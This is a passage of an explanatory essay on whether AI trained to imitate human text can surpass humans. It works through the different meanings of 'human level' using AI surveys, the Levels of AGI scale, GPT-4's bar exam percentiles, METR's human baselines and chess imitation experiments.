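# What "human level" means in the claim that AI trained on human text cannot surpass humans

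## The objection and the phrase it depends on

The imitation-ceiling objection is the argument that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot exceed human level if it is trained to imitate human output. The objection comes up mostly in discussions of future models. Some people use it to predict that progress will level off. Others go further and conclude that language models cannot pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or of humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Both conclusions depend on the phrase "human level", which writers on AI use in at least half a dozen ways.

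### How a language model learns from human text

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pre-training, uses a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then looks up the token the writer used and calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a contract reads "This agreement is subject to the laws of" and the next word is "England". The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave "England" a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and goes on to the next stretch.

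That penalty doesn't measure truth or quality. If a writer habitually gets sums wrong, the model's penalty is lowest when it predicts the wrong sum, which is why the objection seems plausible.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries something and receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behavior more likely, with no human example to copy. The score can come from human evaluators, who sometimes give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. It can also come from a machine that checks whether a program runs or a proof holds. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, according to Silver and Sutton (2025) in *Welcome to the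 Era of Experience*. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that reinforcement learning on machine-generated tasks has recently come to play a major role in training language models.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. Developers train language models to imitate human text.
2. An imitator cannot exceed what it imitates.
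3. So language models stop at human level.
4. A catastrophe would require AI above human level.
5. So language models pose no catastrophic risk.

People rarely state the argument in explicit steps. The blog post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reports a version of steps 1 to 3 from small talk at a housewarming party, along with the reasoning that probably lies behind step 2. By this reasoning, nobody today knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it is not in the text, and a model can predict the text perfectly well without knowing it. The same applies to proofs that no mathematician has found. The post rejects this reasoning, arguing that text records more of the world than its writers understand. But whether step 2 is true is a separate question from whether the five steps form a valid argument.

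Step 1 describes only pre-training, so a defender of the objection must also address reinforcement learning. One decent partial answer draws on Silver and Sutton, who argue that when people judge a model's actions before the results are known, the model cannot discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. Kahn gives the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts commenting on the game thought it was a mistake, but it later proved a key to the win. Human raters might well have marked it down. So human limits can enter a model through people's ratings as well as their writing. But this answer does not cover training with a proof checker, which has none of the raters' preferences.

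Many people accept steps 1 to 3 but not steps 4 and 5, because they expect another kind of AI to surpass people. The clearest case is Silver and Sutton, who think imitation on its own "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks, but predict in the same essay that systems learning from their own experience will. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on that premise. In April 2026 the British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), announced that it was backing him. People with this outlook see the ceiling on imitation as a reason to build something else, not as reassurance about AI as a whole.

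*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) comes closest to a scholarly defense of the whole chain, but its claim is narrower than the popular version. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator is by assumption a good one. They consider the risk from imitators small compared with the risk from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train for competence rather than likeness to people. Current language models get a good deal of reinforcement learning after pre-training, so it is unclear how many of them this reassurance covers.

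Cohen and Hutter's argument also depends on how closely a system resembles people, whereas the five-step version depends on how capable it is. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes a related distinction between "human-like" intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, and "human-level" intelligence, which performs as well as ours by any means. A system can have either without the other, so the fact that it learned by copying people does not by itself determine how well it performs.

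### When the conclusion follows

Even if every premise is true under some reading, the conclusion follows only if "human level" means the same thing in steps 3 and 4. Otherwise the argument contains an equivocation, the fallacy in which a word changes meaning between steps. An example is "Feathers are light, what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark," where "light" refers first to weight and then to color.

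It is easy to shift between meanings of "human level" here because steps 2 and 4 are most plausible under different ones. Pre-training text includes the work of specialists in every field, so the ceiling step 2 could support is set by the best writers on each subject. Step 4 is easiest to believe if "human level" means the level of one person, who works at a human pace and whom everyone else can outvote or arrest. A model could match the best chemist at chemistry, the best lawyer at law, and the best specialist in every other field without exceeding the first ceiling. Such a model would be very different from one person, especially if its owner ran ten thousand copies of it.

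Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis they call the "abstraction barrier", which says that systems that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones. They allow that this barrier could hold any single instance of a model at about human level while a large collective of instances still went far beyond it. Whether such a model stops at human level then depends on whether the claim is about one instance or the collective.

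A defender can repair the argument by using one meaning of "human level" throughout, but each step then has to be true under that meaning. If "human level" is the ability of one ordinary person, the defender has to explain in step 3 why a model trained on experts' writing would not exceed ordinary ability. If it is the ability of the best specialist in every field, the defender has to explain in step 4 why nothing at that level could do catastrophic harm.

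### What a claim of "human level" has to specify

Every claim that a system is human-level compares it with a reference human, the person or group whose performance sets the standard. The claim must also specify several other things before anyone can check it. Suppose a firm wants a forty-page German supply contract translated into English, and a seller describes its software as human-level at the job.

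| What the claim must state | For the contract |
|---|---|
| Which tasks | Translating the full text of commercial contracts from German into English, but not advising on them or negotiating them |
| Which people | A bilingual office worker, a qualified legal translator, or the best legal translator working in those two languages |
| With what time and tools | A week with legal dictionaries and the client's earlier contracts, or an afternoon without them |
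| How reliably | How many contracts in a thousand come back with an error that changes somebody's obligations |
| At what speed | Minutes or days per contract |
| In what number | One contract at a time, or a thousand in the same afternoon |

Suppose the software matches a qualified legal translator on average quality and finishes in three minutes, but drops a "not" from one contract in fifty, where the translator does so in one in five hundred. The seller, the firm's lawyers and a manager can then judge it differently without getting any fact wrong. The seller calls it human-level because of its average quality. The lawyers call it worse than human because they have to deal with the missing "not". The manager, who has a thousand contracts to get through by Friday, sees that it can do a job no translator could.

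Published comparisons leave the same details unspecified. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that "human-level" results depend on the test and on who took it, often graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. They cite one set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field scored about 70% and the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88%. They also cite a study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, in which the best reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. AI could therefore be reported as better or worse than humans, depending on which comparison is used.

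*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Under it, a developer who compares a model with people should report how many people took part, how long they had, and any important difference between the people's test and the model's.

Definitions of "human level" can be very strict about reliability. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) requires a system to do at least as well as humans on every instance of a task. A system fails this standard if there is even one computer program that people can provably verify and it cannot. The standard is sensible for the paper's mathematical results, but it would probably disqualify most individual humans too, since any one person fails on problems that somebody else can solve.

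Writers disagree on whether speed belongs in the comparison. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four San Diego academics believe language models already have general intelligence by the standard of an individual human, and that they leave speed out of the definition. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their description of superintelligence, which covers doing the work of a large expert organization in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

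### The definitions in circulation

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, defines human-level AI as "AI which can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately". It then discusses what this definition leaves open, such as whether a system counts if it costs ten billion dollars a year to run, or whether machines that replaced every hairdresser and gave slightly worse haircuts for far less money would have reproduced what hairdressers do.

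The group mainly distinguishes between human level at any cost and human level at the cost of a human. It considers the first the relevant one for whether an AI might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction, and the second for jobs, very fast economic growth or AI that speeds up its own development. So even a person worried only about catastrophe may need to consider both, depending on how they think the catastrophe would happen.

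Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complicates step 4. Machines develop different skills at different rates, so by the time an AI has the last human skill, it will be far better than people at many of the others, as computers already are at arithmetic. If "human level" means at least as good as a person at everything, the first system to reach it would be what most people call extremely superhuman, and there may be no period when AI is at human level but not above it.

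Surveys of AI researchers mostly use the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead of "human level". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey that 352 machine learning researchers answered, defined the term as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition specifies both the tasks and the cost. It also requires machines to outperform human workers, not just match them, so respondents were forecasting something that would count as above human level under the imitation-ceiling objection.

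Wording strongly affected the answers. The same survey asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every occupation too, yet respondents put full automation much later, with an even chance only after 122 years. Either they saw a difference between tasks and occupations that the definitions do not contain, or the two phrases led them to imagine different things.

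Not all later surveys are comparable with the 2016 one. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey gave respondents a definition of "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same abbreviation as "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The 2022 and 2023 surveys returned to the 2016 wording, so their forecasts can be compared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents in 2023 saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast.

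Other definitions are less demanding. The questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) also uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", but for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The other surveys' definitions cover every task and compare the machine with all workers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities that well-educated individuals often have as its standard, and expressly excludes their combined knowledge. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which many writers use as another name for human-level AI. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a model but disagree about whether it is at human level, each citing a published definition.

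### Whether the phrase has a meaning at all

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar makes a more radical case against the phrase, arguing that "human" is not a well-defined comparison class. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks or agreed way to combine their abilities. He adds that even a comparison with a representative person would not measure generality, because people are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at much else, including arithmetic with large numbers. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

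Majumdar's replacement is a statement that lists what it depends on, $\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$. Here $A$ is the system, $\mathcal{T}$ a family of tasks, $\mu$ a rule for how often each task comes up, $\Pi$ a measure of performance, and $B$ a budget of resources such as computing power, time and tools. Majumdar proves that the statement can be true under one choice of $\mu$ and false under another. He takes one task the system does well and one it does badly. The statement is true if $\mu$ puts all its weight on the first task and false if it puts all its weight on the second.

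This result shows less than it may seem to, because nobody would judge a system on a single task. A second result is closer to practice. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, and the translation software passes on the firm's usual contracts. If a tenth of next year's contracts are of a kind it cannot handle, it will no longer pass, even though the software hasn't changed. Majumdar describes the shifts that can cause this as arbitrarily small, but his proof requires a shift larger than the failure rate the definition allows.

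The imitation-ceiling objection can survive most of this. Its reference human need not be a standard everyone accepts, but the tasks, tools, speed and numbers must be specified and stay the same in steps 3 and 4. The people the objection is meant to answer must also specify these details, since "above human level" is as undefined as "at human level" without them.

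## Typical person, expert or best in the world

A system's depth is how well it does a single task compared with people who do that task. Writers who call a system's depth "human-level" usually have one of four reference humans in mind, and these four would differ greatly in how well they translated the German supply contract. The median adult, meaning the middle-ranked adult in the world, reads no German and would produce nothing usable. The median practitioner is the middle-ranked professional legal translator. A top practitioner might be the best in a hundred of those translators. The best person alive is a single translator, and nobody knows who that is.

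Yampolskiy (2020) opens *Human ≠ AGI* with an imaginary company that announces a human-level AI. The system can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number, and the company explains that most people can't either. Its claim is true by the standard of the median adult, but the product is nearly useless. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy points out that only a tiny subset of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics, so a system that matched them would be human-level by a standard that almost no human meets.

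Romero and colleagues want to replace these labels with a measure of how rare an ability is. If a proportion $p$ of the world's population would solve a problem, the problem's level is $L = -\log_B p$. With $B = 10$, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can solve is at level 3. Because nobody has tested the world's population, they had language models estimate its success rates from the results of groups that did take a test. Where they could check such estimates against real results, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles but 12 to 16 on an international school test in mathematics and science. They also found that the steps on existing difficulty scales are very uneven. One step up made success about 32 times rarer when the difficulty came from the volume of material, but only about 5 times rarer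 when it came from the knowledge required.

### The "Levels of AGI" scale

"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the best-known attempt to quantify depth. Its scale has five levels of performance, above a level for software with no AI.

| Level | What a system must match | Example for a single task |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | An unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
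| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles count only "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose one adult in a thousand can translate a commercial contract from German. The median member of that group is at the 99.95th percentile of all adults. A system that matched this person would be rated Competent, and it would do the task better than almost all adults and half of the people anyone would consider hiring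 for it.

Even Morris and colleagues use the wrong comparison group in one case. They rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. That reason compares it with people in general, most of whom can't draw, but the scale's own rule requires a place in the top tenth of adults who can. DALL-E 2 may have deserved the rating anyway, and the paper describes its placements as approximate.

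The top two levels are also far apart. In a profession with a million members, ten thousand people are at or above the 99th percentile, and a system could reach that point while all ten thousand remained better than it. The best person alive is hard to use as a standard, except in fields such as chess where people compete in public and keep records. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, considered requiring a system to equal the highest scorer in a human sample. They preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate.

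That paper is Google DeepMind's follow-up to "Levels of AGI" and shares three authors with it, but it uses a different human reference group. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. This suits their plan to measure ten broad faculties, such as memory and attention, which every adult has to some degree, so there is no unskilled group to leave out. But "50th percentile" can be a far lower standard in the 2026 paper than in the 2023 one, at least for tasks that take professional training.

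### One exam score, four percentiles

A percentile needs a group of people with known scores. "Levels of AGI" includes no test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* noted in 2024 that it also has no method for establishing the human comparison. Professional exams are attractive because thousands of people have already taken them.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 has long been obsolete, but the argument about its score is still useful because it was mainly about who the other test takers were.

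The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. It is scored out of 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298, with 158 on multiple choice and 140 on essays. The most common pass mark is 270.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for GPT-4's percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The exam's publisher doesn't release percentiles, so people generally use old charts from Illinois, which ran a similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

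The July exam has repeat takers too. To exclude them, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of first-time scores. He assumed a bell curve, took its average (287.6) from the publisher's data and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. That put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers. He then dropped everyone who scored below 270 to compare the model with people who had passed.

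| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, mostly repeating the exam | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Among those who passed, the paper puts GPT-4's score on the whole exam at the 48th percentile in the abstract and the 45th in the results. The 45th is correct. About 62% of first-time takers scored below GPT-4, and 31% scored below the pass mark. So of every 100 first-time takers, 69 passed, and about 31 of those (45%) scored below GPT-4. The 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

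So the same answers ranked in the top tenth or slightly below the middle, depending on which test takers they were compared with. On the essays, which Martínez considers closest to a lawyer's daily work, the change of comparison group moved GPT-4 from well above average to the bottom sixth. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he told the New York State Bar Association that people who pass are the right group if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*.

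His argument seems right, but people who have just passed the bar exam don't represent the median practitioner either. They have spent weeks preparing for this test, and they gain little from points beyond the pass mark. A lawyer with twenty years of practice might well do worse on it. For the task of practicing law, the "Levels of AGI" scale would require a sample of working lawyers, and none of the four groups is one.

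The score was also less reliable than it looked. Official graders have training, a detailed rubric and a set of practice essays that they mark blind until their marks agree. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays instead compared them with sample good answers from Maryland, whose scores were unpublished. If they were nine points too generous, the essay result drops from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. The score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 got 70.9% correct with a bare request to answer and 79.5% with a fuller prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

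The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is much better supported than the claim that it beat 90% of test takers. Its score was 28 points above a fixed pass mark, and that margin doesn't depend on who else took the exam.

### How researchers move a human baseline

Most AI tests have no existing set of human scores, so researchers have to hire people to take them. The resulting human baseline can vary by a factor of ten or more, depending on whom they hire and the conditions they set.

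METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared models with skilled professionals in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It timed the professionals on software and research tasks, then estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Because the measure is based on human working time, anything that makes the people slower makes the model look better.

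The choice of people had the largest effect. METR gave five problems from one of its own software projects to both the staff who maintained the code and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both earned full marks. All were competent programmers, but the maintainers already knew the code. If an AI model makes the same repair, whether it counts as a 5-minute or an 81-minute task depends on whose time is used. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, which suggests that the time horizon compares a model with a capable professional who has just started a new job.

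METR also paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to something more lucrative. To reduce this effect, they took task lengths only from successful attempts, which makes the hard tasks look shorter than they are. When they calculated a time horizon for the human participants in the same way as for the models, it was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay for eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues regard this figure as an artifact of the payment scheme. Taken literally, it would mean that o3 had already overtaken the professionals it was being measured against.

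*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, pays workers in a way that addresses some of this. They still earn more for working faster, but a reviewer sends poor work back, and revision time counts toward the total. If one worker takes more than 1.3 times as long as another on the same task, the researchers hire a third.

Time limits can also determine whose performance counts toward the baseline. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for testing AI systems. *VISTA* (2026) reports that its organizers recruited 486 members of the public with no special training. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard stop at 30. The baseline for each level of a game is roughly the median number of moves among first-time players who completed that level, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck or ran out of time before finishing it. It therefore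 describes the median adult who succeeded, who on a hard level could be quite different from the median adult.

The opposite approach is to make the humans as good as possible. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, the researchers hired 24 people with direct experience of the problems, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each person to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two people then attempted each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline".

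Taking the best of several people's results raises the human standard. If researchers pick $n$ people at random from a group and keep the best result, that result will on average be a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the way up the group. That is the 67th percentile for two people and the 91st for ten. A system that falls just short of the best of two experts may therefore be better than the typical expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify using a human figure that is neither an average nor the same kind of figure they report for the model. It also asks for the participants' qualifications and how the developer recruited them.

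Human baselines also depend on the tools people use. Some of METR's participants had AI assistance on the longest research tasks, so their scores may be higher than unaided people would have managed. The human baseline in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) consists of two people per task, with a soft limit of four hours and help from Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The AI agent under test did worse than the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but saying only that humans still beat AI at this work would omit that the humans had AI help.

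It is often sensible to allow people tools in these comparisons. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which is usefully compared with a driver who has modern driver-assistance features, since that is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues would give people at least the tools the AI system is expected to use, but they see a problem with this in tests of memory, because a history quiz taken with internet access measures the ability to search. The bar exam raised a milder version of this problem. People sit it without books, whereas GPT-4, in Martínez's view, had in effect taken it open-book, because it had absorbed so much relevant text in training.

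For the imitation-ceiling objection, the people in the comparison should probably work without AI, because the score of a person assisted by a current model partly measures the model.

### Whether general intelligence should include most people

All of this concerns how to measure people once someone has chosen them. People argue more heatedly about the separate question of whether the standard for general intelligence should be ordinary competence or the ability to do original work, which few people have.

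In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), the four academics whose view Johnson reports, treat ordinary competence as human level. They use three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that leading models had met the lower two. They wrote in February 2026, before most of that year's AI proofs of famous open problems in mathematics.

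The best argument for defining "human level" by the typical person is that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes most of them is flawed. Many strict definitions require the ability to do anything that any human can do, but it is hard to name a person who meets that standard. Einstein, for example, would also have needed to be able to perform heart surgery and win at Go. Calling this standard "human-level" is also misleading. It lets someone say that machines are nowhere near human level even when they have passed most humans at most of the tasks under discussion, and a listener who takes the phrase at face value will badly underestimate the machines.

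People on the other side care more about what the concept is for than whether the definition fits the word "human". General AI interests people because of what it might bring about, such as new science, new weapons or an economy that no longer needs workers. Only a small minority of people produce new science or technology, so a machine that equals the median adult could arrive without leading to any such discoveries. But once somebody declares that general AI is here, people who have spent years reading about those discoveries will assume they are imminent. On this view, a definition that includes most humans describes a milestone of little importance.

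The term "superintelligence", usually suggested for systems more capable than a typical person, only partly solves the problem. Many people use it for systems far beyond the best humans, as the "Levels of AGI" scale does with its top level, which leaves no name for a system that equals a very good research scientist. The same scale shows how much respected definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues place several older ones, including a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at the Competent level, which is the 50th percentile. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at the Exceptional level, which is the 99th.

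Both sides could make more use of the fact that people learn. The median adult can't translate a contract from German today but could learn to in a few years, given a reason. Measuring only present skills therefore underestimates ordinary people, and some definitions use the ability to learn new tasks instead. One compromise is to compare a system with a median adult who has had a month's training in each task. This is a decent standard for playing chess or processing invoices, but not for surgery, which nobody could safely perform after a month's training. The definition therefore also has to specify the amount of training.

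Yampolskiy separates "human-level" intelligence from general intelligence. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. By that definition, no human has ever been generally intelligent, and "human-level" describes something less. For example, software can predict a person's age and sex from a photograph of the retina, which he lists among the abilities that unaided people are unlikely ever to learn. His position is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary idea that people are the model for general intelligence.

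The argument for defining "human level" as ordinary competence is stronger, but the stricter definition better identifies which abilities would change the world. The stricter definition also makes it less reassuring to claim that AI trained on human text cannot surpass humans, because a model that stops at that level can still do original work as the best scientists do.

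## Whether an imitator stops at the best person it imitates

Step 2 of the imitation-ceiling objection holds that an imitator cannot exceed what it imitates. Developers can get past human examples with reinforcement learning, but step 2 is about imitation alone and has to be judged without it. Some people who accept step 2 think a model blends all its training text and so writes like an average person. Others think a model could match the best writer in the text but never do better.

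### Why a predictor doesn't write average text

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting how a particular text continues. In the German supply contract, the word *unverzüglich* means "without undue delay" to a lawyer, while a casual translator may write "immediately". Suppose half the examples in the training text come from law firms, which use the legal phrase 90% of the time, and half from language-learning forums, whose users choose it 10% of the time. A model that ignored the source would give the legal phrase a probability of 50% everywhere, and its average penalty would be about 0.69. A model that used letterheads and numbered clauses to tell the sources apart could give the phrase 90% in law-firm text and 10% in forum text, which would lower the average penalty to about 0.33. Training therefore pushes the model to continue each text as its kind of writer would, whether lawyer or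 learner.

Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that people also tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. It will also sound like an astrologer on astrology, because it imitates whoever writes most about a subject, which helps only if those people are right.

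Chess allows a cleaner test, because players have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model only to predict the next character in written records of games. He found an estimate of the players' skill in the model's internal numbers, and when he added a pattern associated with high skill to them, the model won up to 2.6 times as often. Its ordinary play had reflected the players it was predicting, though it could play better. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a network that was given the ratings directly. It was trained on 256 million positions from players rated 400 to 2800, and could then be used to predict play at any rating.

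Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested what happens when a network lacks relevant context. They trained two almost identical networks on online games and gave only one the players' clocks. People played far worse when short of time. Their average loss per move, as judged by a chess engine, rose from 60 hundredths of a pawn with plenty of time to 136 with less than 5% of their time left. The network without clocks learned a single compromise between calm and hurried play, so it was weaker than players who had plenty of time and 14.9 hundredths of a pawn stronger than players who were about to run out. The network with clocks stayed within a few hundredths of a pawn of human play throughout.

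In positions where players had almost no time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and that network on 11.4%. When the researchers changed the network's inputs to show plenty of time on the clock, its blunder rate on the same boards fell to 9.0%. A predictor averages across people or circumstances when it has no way to tell them apart, and a long document usually offers many ways.

### How errors cancel

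Context can bring a model up to the level of the people who write in that context, but not above it. The simplest candidate for exceeding that level is a majority vote.

Suppose a firm puts a yes-or-no question to eleven advisers. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one adviser's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

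$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{11-k}\approx 0.75$$

If eleven advisers are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the figure is about 98%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires members who are reasonably independent and better than chance, as *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) puts it. If each of the eleven were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 25% of the time. If all eleven copied their answers from one textbook that was right 60% of the time, voting would not improve on 60%.

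A language model can take this vote without anyone setting one up. Suppose seven advisers answered yes and four no, and a model learned from their answers. It would give yes a probability of 7/11, or 64%. Software then has to turn the probabilities into an answer, and it uses a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

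At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. It answers yes 64% of the time, which is like asking one adviser at random, so over many questions it is right 60% of the time. At 0.5, the chance of a yes rises to 75%, and at 0.1 it is above 99%. Near zero, the software always gives the majority's answer and is right about 75% of the time, although the model is the same.

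### The chess experiment

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works in practice. They define "transcendence" as a model outperforming every expert in the set it was trained only to imitate. Their "experts" were ordinary players on Lichess, a free chess site. From about a billion games from 2023, they made three training sets, limited to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained small language models to predict the game records one character at a time. The models received no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

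To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three strength settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game. They repeated these games at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 | Better than every player it imitated? |
|---|---|---|
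| 1000 | About 1500 (about 1450 elsewhere in the paper) | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | No significant gain over its sources | No |

A gap of 500 points is large. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. But the models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Let $R(f_i)$ be the average score of expert $i$ and $k$ the number of experts. If every expert is equally likely to answer every question, a perfect imitator $\hat{f}$ run at a temperature of 1 has the score

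$$R(\hat{f})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is an average of the experts' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So a version of step 2 is provably true for a model that gives each answer exactly as often as people do, but a model doesn't have to be run that way. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if always taking the most probable answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature. This can happen even with a single expert. If she knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, the most probable answer is still the right one.

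The argument still fails if a defender replies that a model at low temperature no longer imitates anybody. That may be a fair point about the word "imitate", but step 1 describes how developers train models, and all of this model's training was imitation.

The gains came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 improved the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by much more where a blunder would have decided the game. At that temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the engine's top-rated move 30% of the time, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1.

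Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its sources were too alike. In their account, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, and those mistakes cancel out across many players. But a 2000 player, they argue, understands things a 1500 player doesn't, so the 1500 player's mistakes aren't just random. In positions common enough to compare, they found that players' choices of move varied less in the sets with higher rating caps. The explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence. All three ended up near 1500 or below, which would also happen if small networks playing without a board couldn't do much better.

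On the forum post *[Linkpost] Transcendence*, one commenter called the result an overhyped name for a simple ensemble effect, meaning the benefit of pooling many judgments, and noted that it breaks down at the high end. Another pointed out that much simpler statistical rules often outperform experts, even when researchers build the rules to predict those experts' judgments. This makes step 2 look worse, since people had seen imitators outperform the people they imitated long before there were chatbots. The failure at the high end is a more serious problem for the idea that cancelling errors could take a model past the best people alive. A 1500 rating, which Lichess gives to newcomers, is far below that level.

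### What follow-up experiments found

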